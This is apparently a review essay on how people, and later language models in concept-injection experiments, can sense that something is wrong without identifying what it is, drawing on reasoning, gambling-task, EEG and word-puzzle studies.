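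| Argument | Conclusion | Conflict if people sense logic | Conflict if people go by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | No | No |
| Valid | Unbelievable | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid | Believable ("roses are flowers") | Yes | No |
| Invalid | Unbelievable ("humans are flowers") | No | Yes |

In Experiment 1, 94 psychology students judged 64 arguments and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They also judged 20 arguments about made-up categories, such as a reptile called a "yesp", with seven seconds for each. The conclusions of these arguments were neither believable nor unbelievable, so the answers should reflect a quick impression of the form alone. The students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

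Experiment 2 tested 151 students, ten of whom the researchers later excluded, on arguments of the "all flowers need water" kind. Half of the students judged ordinary arguments, and the other half judged arguments in which a nonsense word replaced one of the terms, as in "All plants need vak; roses need vak; therefore roses are plants". On the timed task, the students accepted 63% of valid arguments and 62% of invalid ones. The table shows average confidence on the main task, where "agree" and "conflict" show whether logic and belief led to the same answer.

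| | Valid, agree | Valid, conflict | Invalid, agree | Invalid, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 76 | 69 | 66 | 72 |
| Experiment 2, ordinary arguments | 82 | 76 | 77 | 79 |
| Experiment 2, nonsense words | 77 | 73 | 69 | 74 |

On valid arguments, students were less confident when logic and belief conflicted, as De Neys would predict. On invalid arguments they were more confident, although the difference for the ordinary arguments in Experiment 2 is too small to be reliable. The reversal also appears when wrong answers to conflict problems are compared with right answers to no-conflict problems, as is usual. In Experiment 1, students were about 9 points less confident in the wrong answers for valid arguments and about 10 points more confident in them for invalid ones.

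These two figures are nearly mirror images because both compare the same two responses, rejecting an unbelievable conclusion and accepting a believable one, but subtract them in opposite directions. When the argument is valid, rejecting the unbelievable conclusion is the wrong answer to a conflict problem, and accepting the believable one is the right answer to a no-conflict problem. When the argument is invalid, accepting the believable conclusion is the wrong answer to a conflict problem, and rejecting the unbelievable one is the right answer to a no-conflict problem. Students were surest when they accepted a believable conclusion, and it made almost no difference whether the conclusion followed.

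Kosourikhina and Handley conclude that people can detect a conflict without a logical intuition, because a disagreement between automatic responses of any kind is enough. For these arguments, their results count strongly against the second premise. If people had been sensitive to the logical error in "roses are flowers", they should have been less sure when they accepted it.

The evidence that people use matching instead is weaker. Someone who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" would be right to accept all four forms, so her intuition would be logical, but based on a different reading of the sentence. Or she may judge that the conclusion is probable given the premises, which is often sensible in everyday life. Kosourikhina and Handley reply that people accept fewer of the invalid arguments when counterexamples come to mind easily, so people cannot always be reading "if" as "if and only if".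 They did not, however, register their analysis plan in advance. Still, all of these explanations imply that people were not reacting to the experimenters' standard of validity.

Some other evidence for logical intuitions has similar problems. In several studies, people rated valid arguments as more likeable than invalid ones, even though nobody had asked them about logic. According to Kosourikhina and Handley, this effect disappeared when later researchers controlled for surface features such as repeated words.

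### Doubt from conflict or confidence from agreement

The base-rate problems do not depend on validity, so this experiment doesn't show whether people are sensitive to probability. Newman addressed this more directly in his thesis by adding neutral problems, whose descriptions give useless details such as a person's height and eye color. These problems contain no conflict, because the description doesn't favor either group. Yet people were slowest and least confident on them. The average confidence rating was 6.2 for neutral problems, 6.7 for conflict problems and 7.0 for no-conflict problems. If conflict were what lowers confidence, the conflict problems should have had the lowest rating.

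People may have been unsure about the neutral problems for a reason unrelated to conflict, such as wondering what the description was for, so this does not show that conflict has no effect. Newman's other comparison is more informative. He varied how lopsided the base rates were, assuming that 995 to 5 contradicts a stereotype much more sharply than 510 to 490. Yet confidence on conflict problems stayed about the same, at 6.6 for the most extreme base rates and 6.7 for the most balanced. Confidence on no-conflict problems rose from 6.8 to 7.3 as the base rates became more extreme.

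This suggests that people are less confident on a conflict problem than on its no-conflict twin at least partly because the twin raises their confidence. They may feel surer than usual when everything they read points the same way. If so, a person's lower confidence on the conflict problem would show that the numbers had affected her, but not that she had detected anything wrong. The participants were using the numbers, because their probability estimates moved toward the base rates as these became more extreme.

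The tempting answer may also not always be an error. When Yang and colleagues told students that a sample contained 700 nurses and 300 writers and that someone in it was creative, they counted "writer" as the biased answer. But "writer" is the better answer if creative people are more than two and a third times as common among writers as among nurses, which is plausible. Yang and colleagues accept that the correct answer is open to dispute, and say they were interested only in whether people noticed the conflict. So a student who hesitated may have noticed that two pieces of evidence conflicted without having made a mistake.

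Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects more generally that researchers who measure how one mental process interferes with another learn little about how the second works on its own. The base rates may interfere with the stereotype because the reader understands probability, or because 995 is a strikingly large number next to the word "nurses".

### Less confident, but still confident

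Even if conflict lowers confidence, people often remain quite sure of their wrong answers. Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Response*, cite experiments in which people who answered incorrectly were on average 85% or even 91.5% confident. It would be odd to say that people this confident know their answers are wrong.

A well-known problem asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but people tend to say 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, compared people's confidence on problems like this with their confidence on general-knowledge questions. In two studies, with 59 and 90 students, those who gave the tempting wrong answer were as confident as when they answered a general-knowledge question *correctly*. In two further studies, people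 were less confident in wrong answers to tricky problems than in right answers to similar problems without the trick, as in De Neys's experiments. Even so, their average confidence in the wrong answers was well above the middle of the scale. Mata concludes that reacting differently to two versions of a problem is a long way from realizing that one has made a mistake.

De Neys and colleagues claimed only that people doubt their answer, not that they are certain it is wrong. They also considered a milder possibility, that people weigh the two answers, find the stereotype more convincing and go with it. Someone who did this would be less sure than usual without having detected an error. De Neys and colleagues think people do more than this, because of an experiment in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. After a conflict problem, people were slower to recognize words associated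 with the tempting answer, as if they had been trying to suppress it. The effect was smaller, but still present, when they had given that answer. This is some evidence that they resisted the answer, but it does not show that they thought it was wrong.

### People who show no sign of a conflict

People also vary widely around the average drop in confidence. In a study that Pennycook and colleagues cite, 44% of participants were no less confident when they gave a wrong answer to a conflict problem. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* likewise reports two distinct groups of participants who differed in sensitivity to conflict.

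Mata and Ferreira reexamined two of their own eye-tracking experiments. Of the people who answered incorrectly, 52% to 56% showed some sensitivity to conflict in one experiment, and 33% to 44% did in the other. They also describe experiments that asked people whether they saw any difference between a conflict problem and a slightly altered version without the conflict. When the researchers made sure people couldn't tell the versions apart by length, only 10.7% of those who had answered incorrectly showed sensitivity.

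Such percentages are hard to interpret. If any difference in the expected direction counts as sensitivity, about half of a group whose eye movements varied at random would appear sensitive. A person who does notice conflicts may also fail to show it in a handful of noisy measurements. Pennycook and colleagues suggest a way to separate real failures from noise. If some people truly miss the conflict, the people who show no effect should mostly be those who give the tempting answer most often, whereas random noise would spread them evenly through the sample. The 44% fit the first pattern, because they were less accurate than the other participants in that study.

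Mata and Ferreira think many of these people never took in the part of the problem that creates the conflict. Someone who reads the bat-and-ball problem too quickly may think the bat costs $1. Ten cents is then the right answer to the problem as they understood it, so they have no conflict to detect. For the same reason, a reader who skimmed claim 3 of the memo would feel no unease at claim 7, however good they were at noticing contradictions.

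### From detecting bias to detecting disagreement

Defenders of logical intuitions have some evidence that people respond to logic. In *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018), coauthored with De Neys, Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues found that the effect of conflict on response times reversed for invalid arguments. Across two studies, people took 9.0 seconds to give a wrong answer to a valid conflict problem and 6.3 seconds to answer its no-conflict counterpart correctly. For invalid arguments, the times were 7.1 and 8.3 seconds. The researchers point out that earlier studies had usually combined the two kinds of argument, so the valid ones were probably producing most of the slowdown on conflict problems.

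Brisson and colleagues saw that people might need longer to evaluate unbelievable conclusions, which would produce this pattern without any sensitivity to conflict, so they compared valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions were equally believable. People still took longer when logic and belief disagreed (9.4 seconds, against 8.8 when they agreed). This is the best evidence that validity matters, but it is weaker evidence about people who answer wrongly, because the comparison appears to include correct answers too. It covered all 185 participants, whereas the earlier comparisons could use only the 56 or 63 who had made the relevant mistakes. Kosourikhina and Handley found no stable difference between valid and invalid arguments after accounting for belief and the person's answer.

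A second reply comes from an experiment by Frey, Johnson and De Neys. According to Mata and Ferreira, among the people in it who answered incorrectly, only those who knew the relevant rule were sensitive to conflict. This result is expected if the rule itself produces one side of the conflict, and hard to explain if people react only to surface features. However, people who know the rule may also read the problems more carefully.

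The most important reply has been to change the theory. Early work described conflict detection as noticing that one's answer violates a norm. De Neys and others now describe it as noticing that any two intuitions disagree, logical or not. In De Neys's latest version, the intuitions a problem triggers together produce a level of uncertainty, and a person starts to deliberate when it is high enough. Kosourikhina and Handley's results fit this theory well. On this view, their students would have felt little conflict about "roses are flowers" because the conclusion seemed both to follow and to be true, and more about "humans are flowers" because it seemed to follow but was obviously false.

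The new theory is more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the old theory's most striking claim. De Neys and colleagues argued in 2011 that people's doubts show they implicitly accept the rules of probability, and so are more rational than their answers suggest. If a clash between any two intuitions can cause doubt, then doubt alone doesn't show that people accept those rules.

The change also makes experiments harder to design. Researchers used to decide which problems contained a conflict by working out the correct answer. Now they have to find out which intuitions a problem produces in each person, independently of the drop in confidence they want to explain. Otherwise their reasoning would be circular, because their only evidence of a conflict would be that drop in confidence. The timed task with made-up categories partly meets this need, since students who accepted more of those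 arguments also accepted more in the main task.

The original argument still supports the claim that many people, though not all, are affected by information they don't mention, and that some of them probably feel a real clash between two responses. They can feel this clash even when their answer is correct. The manager would probably have felt just as uneasy about the memo's dates if the two new members had signed their contracts in May and both claims had been true.

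## Telling what cannot be reported from what was not asked

People who called Paul a doctor almost never mentioned the base rates while thinking aloud, but people thinking aloud aren't asked about base rates. Any claim that someone detected a problem without identifying it faces this difficulty. Researchers can show from a person's behavior that she detected a problem, but their evidence that she couldn't identify it is usually that she didn't report it. She may not have reported it because the question was vague, came too late or was about the wrong thing.

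### What makes a question fair

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two criteria for deciding whether unreported knowledge is unconscious. The information criterion requires researchers to ask about the information that actually drives the person's behavior, which may not be what they assume. The sensitivity criterion requires a test that can detect all the person's relevant conscious knowledge, ideally by giving her the same cues she had when she acted. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, keep both criteria and add two more. Researchers should ask as soon as possible, and the answers should not depend on irrelevant influences, such as a wish to look good.

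The information criterion gives the shoppers who chose among identical stockings a better defense than they had before. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer it" will end up with the right-most pair, although she has compared only quality. Newell and Shanks argue that she would be right to cite quality and to deny that position influenced her. They compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, whom nobody would describe as unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. The interviewers did not ask the shoppers whether they had used such a rule, so the experiment can't show whether this defense is correct.

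The sensitivity criterion raises a doubt about the arrow experiments, because people who have to identify a long series of nearly invisible stimuli may stop trying. Newell and Shanks describe experiments by Pratte and Rouder in which people identified such stimuli more accurately when the researchers mixed in some easier ones. Some participants in the arrow experiments may therefore have seen slightly more of the primes than their chance-level answers suggested.

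Newell and Shanks conclude from their review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the quality of such evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but think this conclusion goes too far. They point out that, to an observer, an unconscious influence looks the same as a split between thinking and the ability to report on it. They argue that the way the mind is organized makes such splits likely.

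### Knowing that an item is wrong and knowing why

A question can also be about the wrong piece of knowledge. English speakers can be certain that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowledge that an item has or lacks a certain structure, from structural knowledge, which is knowledge of the structure itself. If a person is conscious of the first but not the second, her judgment feels like intuition. If she is conscious of neither, she feels that she is guessing, even if her guesses are better than chance.

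They tested the distinction on 25 volunteers, who copied out 18 strings of letters that followed a complex set of rules. The researchers mentioned the rules only afterward, when they asked the volunteers to judge whether new strings obeyed them. After each of 116 judgments, the volunteers ticked its basis. "Guess" meant they might as well have flipped a coin, and "intuition" meant they had some confidence but no idea why they were right. The other options were rules they could state, memory of the earlier strings, and knowledge they already had.

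The volunteers judged 64% of the strings correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They attributed 81% of their answers to guesswork or intuition, and both kinds of answer were correct more often than chance. Among the 15 people with enough answers to compare, accuracy was 65% for answers based on guesswork or intuition and 76% for answers based on rules or memory.

The options seem to mark a real difference. Everyone judged each string twice, and people who relied on rules or memory were more likely to make the same mistake both times, as someone consciously applying a wrong rule would. But only ten people gave enough answers for the comparison.

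The experiment still does not meet the sensitivity criterion, because the volunteers reported whether they had a reason but did not have to look for one. Someone who vaguely felt that strings rarely start with a certain pair of letters might tick "intuition" because this hardly seemed like a rule. Asking her to state the full set of rules instead would violate the information criterion, since people can do well at such tasks by noticing common fragments or resemblances to strings they have seen.

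The manager's feeling that the memo is off resembles judgment knowledge without structural knowledge. When she says "I don't know what's wrong", she means she cannot name the clash. She may still be aware that she has good grounds for doubt, and her doubt may be more than a guess.

### The card game

In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues claimed that people can choose well before they know what makes a choice good. They had people play the Iowa Gambling Task, a game in which players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing in advance what each deck wins or loses. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, but some also carry such large losses that these decks lose $25 per card on average. Every card in the other two decks wins only $50, but the losses are smaller, so these decks gain $25 per card on average.

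The researchers interrupted the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players to say all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. At around card 50, on average, players first expressed a hunch that some decks were better, and at around card 80 they could explain why. The researchers also measured players' skin conductance, which rises with arousal. They reported that players who did not yet have a hunch had already begun to prefer the good decks and to show more arousal before drawing from a bad one. They concluded that unconscious bodily signals, which they called somatic markers, guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

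The key result was a preference for good decks before participants had any hunch. According to Newell and Shanks, this preference was not statistically significant in the original study, and two later replications found no such preference.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, also suspected that the questions were too vague to bring out everything players knew. They asked 20 students the original questions and another 20 much more specific ones, at the same points in the game. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game, and estimated how much they would win or lose with each. They also estimated each deck's winning amount, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and the average size of those losses. The researchers could use these last three estimates to calculate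 an expected result for each deck. For example, a player who thinks a deck wins $100 per card, and that five cards in ten also carry a loss averaging $250, has described a deck that loses 0.5 × 250 − 100 = $25 per card.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, judging each choice by the results the player had experienced so far. One of the $100 decks produces nine wins in a row before its first loss, which is $1,250, so a player who has seen only the wins has good reason to prefer it.

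With these questions, most players already seemed to know something at card 20. By then, 80% gave their highest rating to one of the two best decks, and 85% named one of them as the deck they would keep. These figures overstate how many players knew, because a player picking at random would be right half the time. If the players who didn't know were guessing, about 70% knew which deck to keep, 30 cards before the average hunch in the original experiment. Throughout the game, players reported the best decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly everyone who chose well could also say which decks were better.

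Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated this comparison with 32 people and also measured their skin conductance. Their results show how much the question and the scoring affect when players appear to gain knowledge. One scoring method counts a player as knowing from her first correct answer, while a stricter one counts her only from the point after which all her answers are correct.

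| Question | Average card, first correct answer | Average card, correct from then on | Never correct from any point on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell all you know; how do you feel? | 43 | 73 | 50% |
| Rate each deck | 22 | 39 | 20% |
| Name one deck to keep | 21 | 47 | 6% |

The averages exclude players who never met the standard. The earliest possible score is 20, so an average of 21 means that nearly everyone included named a good deck the first time they were asked. Many of them later changed their minds or fell behind as the losses came in.

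Fernie and Tunney found that players had no reliable preference for the good decks before they showed knowledge, and a strong one afterward. Skin conductance before a draw did not differ between the good and bad decks in either period. The researchers used the lenient scoring for the vague questions and the strict scoring for the specific ones, partly because the resulting dates for the onset of knowledge agreed with each other and with the point at which choices improved. Their finding that knowledge and good choices arrive together therefore depends partly on how they scored the answers.

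The bodily signals may reflect how much is at stake rather than whether a deck is bad. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the large wins and losses. Players then showed more arousal before drawing from the good decks, even though they preferred them.

In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) accept that the finer questions reveal considerable knowledge and that asking people what they know is a poor test for unconscious knowledge. They argue that their theory never required conscious knowledge to be absent, because it is about whether emotional signals help people decide. Their main evidence is that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them, without the usual rise in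 arousal. If this interpretation is correct, emotion matters for acting on knowledge, which is a different claim from the one people remember from the 1997 paper.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that a player may work out her estimates only when asked for them, and may choose by some other route. The specific questions could also create the awareness they are supposed to measure. The questions did not noticeably change how well people played, but someone who has to rate four decks every ten cards may notice things she would otherwise have used without noticing. The challenge therefore removes the evidence that good choices come before reportable knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge people report guides their choices.

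Even when asked the specific questions, many of Fernie and Tunney's players gave poor estimates of what the decks paid, and some expected to gain from the bad decks. They could tell which decks were better but couldn't accurately explain why. This is a modest case of good judgment with poor understanding, though, as the players knew which decks they preferred and could remember particular wins and losses.

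### Betting instead of reporting

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problems with questioning people by asking them to bet. Scholarpedia's *Post-decision wagering* describes a method in which a person makes a decision and then stakes money on it, winning the stake if she was right and losing it if she was wrong. If she knows she is right, she should bet high.

Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes how wagering worked with G.Y., a man with blindsight, who can respond to things in part of his visual field that he says he does not see. He judged correctly on 70% of trials whether a faint pattern was present, but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. When he consciously saw the stimulus, he bet high. The same team, led by Navindra Persaud, also tried wagering with the card game. According to Newell and Shanks, players began to prefer the good decks at around card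 40 but did not bet more on them until around card 70.

A low bet can also reflect caution. If a person thinks she has a probability *p* of being right, each extra dollar she bets gains her *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so she should bet high whenever *p* is above one half. But if losing a dollar feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, she should bet high only when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or above two thirds. Someone who is 60% sure would then bet low, just as she would if she had no idea. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers removed the effect of loss aversion, bets in the card game closely matched people's choice of decks.

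According to Fernie and Tunney, answering the specific questions also led Persaud's players to place good bets earlier, but not to choose the good decks any earlier. This is some evidence that the questions can make people aware of what they are already doing. Wagering therefore gives useful information about confidence, especially when a bet is high, but a low bet is no better than silence as proof that someone knows nothing.

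### Signals in the brain after an error

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up signs of an error without anyone being asked a question. After a person presses the wrong key in a fast task, two signals usually appear in the recording. The first, the error-related negativity, is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that starts around the time of the press and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. A smaller dip follows correct responses. The second, the error positivity, is a slower rise farther back on the head, strongest about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

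The early signal comes so soon after an error that it seemed to register the error before the person was aware of anything. Shalgi and Deouell (2013) review the evidence in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* A 2001 experiment found that the signal was as large after errors people failed to report as after errors they reported. Shalgi and Deouell count eleven studies with this result and six that found a smaller signal after unreported errors.

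They suspected that the disagreement came from people who partly noticed an error but did not report it. Suppose the signal averages 10 units after a noticed error and 4 after a correct response. If people noticed half of the errors they failed to report, the average for "unnoticed" errors would be 7, even if the signal was only 4 when they noticed nothing. An experiment whose participants were cautious about reporting errors would find a large signal after "unnoticed" errors, while one whose participants reported every suspicion would not.

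To separate these cases, Shalgi and Deouell (2012) asked people to say after each response whether it was right or wrong, and then to bet money on that judgment. When people made an error but bet high that they had been right, the early signal was no larger than after a correct response. It was large when they reported an error and bet high on that. When they bet low, it was in between, whether or not they had made an error. The main objection to wagers does not apply here, because the conclusion rests on the high bets and not the low ones.

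The result undermines the best-known evidence for unconscious error detection, but it doesn't show that awareness causes the signal or is necessary for it. If an unconscious signal makes people less confident, choosing the trials on which they were most confident also chooses those on which the signal was weakest. Shalgi and Deouell themselves suggest that the early signal comes before awareness and contributes to it. People may also have missed some errors because they didn't take in the stimulus properly, in which case their brains lacked the information needed to detect the error.

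Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, masked the stimulus itself. As Shalgi and Deouell report, the early signal was absent when people could not see the stimulus, yet people who had to say whether they had made an error still did better than chance. In both studies, then, the early signal was absent without awareness. The studies differ on whether people can still detect their errors, and only Charles and colleagues required people to guess about stimuli they had not seen.

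Charles and colleagues explain their result by proposing two routes from stimulus to response. A fast unconscious route can trigger a key press, while a slower conscious route forms the person's intended response. The early signal reflects a mismatch between the two, so it can't occur if the person saw too little to form an intention. The remaining unconscious evidence may still give her a hunch that she got it wrong. This explanation fits both studies, but a forced guess that beats chance is a weak form of detection, and the person may not feel that anything is wrong until someone asks.

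Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, showed that people can knowingly report an error without the early signal. Participants had to identify a letter surrounded by other letters, which they knew always called for the wrong key. On a third of trials, a mask replaced the middle letter, so they could not know the right answer. If they responded to the surrounding letters on these trials, most of the 33 participants could still report that they had made an error. These errors produced the late signal but not the early one.

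The participants knew what the problem was, even though they didn't know what would have been right. They knew they had pressed the key for the surrounding letters, which the instructions said was always a mistake. So this is not detection without identification, although it looks like it at first.

The late signal follows awareness much more closely. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011) found no late signal after errors that their 14 participants had not noticed. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) recorded the signal in 28 people, who reported 68% of their errors by pressing a second key. The signal rose faster when people reported the error sooner, and reached about the same height just before each report. This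 suggests that evidence of an error builds up until there is enough for a report. For a fraction of a second, a person may have some evidence that she is wrong before she can say so, but this delay concerns whether she made an error, not what the error was.

People can also correct errors that they barely notice. In *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, Ficarella, Rochet and Burle recorded small muscle contractions that would have led to the wrong response if they had been stronger. People corrected all of these efficiently but were poor at noticing them. Something in the nervous system must have registered that a muscle was wrongly active, and which one it was. This is good evidence that control can work without much awareness, but the manager's situation is almost the reverse, because she feels that something is wrong and has no correction for it.

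### Three words with a hidden link

Bowers, Regehr and colleagues (1990), in *Intuition in the Context of Discovery*, gave people a puzzle that separates noticing a connection from naming it. A participant sees two sets of three words, such as "playing, credit, report" and "still, pages, music". In only one set is there a single word that goes with all three. Here that word is "card", which makes "playing card", "credit card" and "report card". The participant tries to find the word, and if she can't, she says which set she thinks has a solution. People chose the right set more than half the time even when they couldn't find the word.

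Later experiments found that this ability is fast. In *On the Speed of Intuition* (2005), Annette Bolte and Thomas Goschke showed people one set of three words at a time and gave them as little as a second and a half to judge whether the words had a common associate. They still did better than chance, including on sets they could not solve.

This design does well on the information criterion because the researchers want to know whether people can name the common associate, and they ask for exactly that. They also ask immediately, with the words in view. The design is weaker on sensitivity because choosing between two sets is easier than producing a word from memory. Someone who could not come up with "card" might have picked it from a list, or might have thought of it and rejected it.

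In another task, Bowers and colleagues revealed up to 15 clues to a word, one at a time, and asked for a guess after each. The guesses tended to get closer in meaning to the solution before people found it. So people who cannot yet name the answer may still know something about it, as they do when a word is on the tip of their tongue.

It is less certain that people sense the hidden word itself. "Credit report" is a common phrase, so a participant might choose that set because those two words go together, not because of "card". Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack proposed in *The Architecture of Intuition* (2009) that related words are easier to process, that this ease feels slightly pleasant, and that people use the feeling to judge whether the words belong together. In experiments, they changed people's judgments by altering how easily people processed the words or how positive they felt.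 If the judgments work this way, people could correctly choose the set that has a solution but be mistaken about why they chose it.

This uncertainty about the process matters less for the narrower claim that people can detect something without identifying it. A person who picks the right set has registered that its words are connected, even though she tried and failed to say how. The word puzzles therefore support this claim better than the other two lines of research do. The card players could report their knowledge when asked properly. The brain recordings mostly show when people become aware of an error, and the one result that goes further depends on guesses about stimuli people could not see. In the word puzzles, people can see all the words and are asked directly for the connection they fail to name. However, the effect is a tendency across many puzzles, so one person's feeling about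 one set of words may easily be wrong. It is also a feeling that the words fit together, not that they clash.

Researchers could test the manager's case in the same way. They would give the memo to many readers and keep those who say that something is wrong but that they have no idea what. They would immediately ask each of these readers, with the memo still in front of them, to pick the two claims most likely to be responsible. The memo has 28 pairs of claims, so if 280 readers chose at random, about ten would pick claims 3 and 7. If 60 picked them, many of those 60 would know roughly where the problem was, although they had sincerely said that they had no idea.

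## Language models that notice a disturbance but misname it

Researchers can directly change a language model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. They therefore know exactly what the disturbance was, whereas they have to infer the cause of a human reader's unease from what she read and did. In several such experiments, models correctly reported that something was there but named the wrong thing.

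### How concept injection works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the last token's final list to compute how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

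Many concepts correspond to particular patterns in these numbers. Concept injection makes use of this in four steps:

1. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. She does the same for many other words and subtracts their average from the "bread" activations. The difference is a vector v that stands for bread.
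3. She gives the model a new text that has nothing to do with bread. As the model processes it, she adds v at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α, so that each affected list h becomes h + αv.
4. She asks the model about its own state.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only three, and the activations were (5, 2, 1) for "bread" and (3, 2, 2) on average. Then v is (2, 0, −1), and adding it at strength α = 4 turns (1, 6, 3) into (9, 6, −1). The text of the prompt stays the same, so nobody could detect the injection by reading it. The injection has no visible effect if α is too small, and the model writes only about bread or produces nonsense if α is too large.

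### Lindsey's experiment and his four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their networks, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

Models learn from human writing, which is full of introspective talk, so they can describe an inner life whether or not the description is true. Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

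- **Accuracy.** The report describes the internal state correctly.
- **Grounding.** The report depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network because its training taught it to is accurate, but its report is not grounded.
- **Internality.** The influence runs inside the model, not through text it has already written. A model that writes three sentences about the sea and then concludes that the sea is on its mind fails this test.
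- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers something about the state before reporting it. If an injection merely pushes it to complete "I am thinking about" with "love", it has registered nothing.

The yes-or-no question addresses the last criterion. A model with an impulse to say "bread" needs some further step to answer "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found such a representation.

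Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought, and only then named the right concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can't infer from the 20% how current models would do.

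In some failures, the injected concept influenced the model's response, but the model did not report it. In one, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injected concept and named it, so his success rate can't show whether noticing and naming are one process. Another of his tests suggests they are separate. He injected random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, at a much higher strength than the concept vectors needed. The model claimed to detect a thought on 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no discernible pattern.

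### Detection without identification in two open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried to separate the two abilities. They tested two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. For Qwen, they injected each concept at 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 61,575 injections.

| | Qwen | Llama |
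|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, depending on the layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Concept named correctly, depending on the layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| Largest gain in detection from priming | 11.4 points | 7.8 points |
| Largest gain in correct naming from priming | 17.7 points | 9.3 points |

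The rates leave out garbled and irrelevant answers. The false-alarm tests were small, and a model that raises false alarms 5% of the time would still have a one-in-five chance of raising none in 30 trials.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word. That doesn't explain the guesses of Llama, which is most likely to answer "Cloud" to the same request but still guessed "apple" more often than any other wrong answer. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. In Lindsey's experiment, a variant of Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave false alarms when he had injected nothing, most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

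Lederman and Mahowald argue that if detection drew on the content of the injection, wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Their grading method weakens this argument. They had another language model grade the answers and told it to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "food" for "hamburger", so it would have counted most near misses as correct. The low rates of correct naming are more persuasive, because they are low even with such generous grading.

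Their second experiment tested whether detection and naming could change independently. The researchers replaced the model's original reply to the explanation of the experiment, "Ok", with the name of the concept they were about to inject, so the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. This priming caused no false alarms when they injected nothing. When they injected the concept, priming improved naming more than detection in both models, and at some layers it had no reliable effect on detection. This is what one would expect if a model first registers that something is unusual and then looks for a likely candidate. But the separation is only partial, since detection also rose at most layers in Qwen. A visible copy of the answer is also bound to help naming more than detection.

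In a third experiment, the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. In those cases, the continuing injection seems to have been pushing Qwen toward the right word as it wrote. At layers 20 to 40, which include the layer with the highest detection rate, stopping early didn't significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so this effect doesn't explain all of its correct answers.

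The timing of the answers is consistent with guessing first and correcting later. Qwen's first token often made clear that it was claiming to detect something. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their judgments after the fact.

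### Saying yes to having hands

Injections do not make the models more inclined to say yes to most ordinary questions. During injections, Qwen and Llama almost never answered yes when asked whether they were human or whether Australia is larger than Asia. Qwen did answer yes 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, which may be related to the apples.

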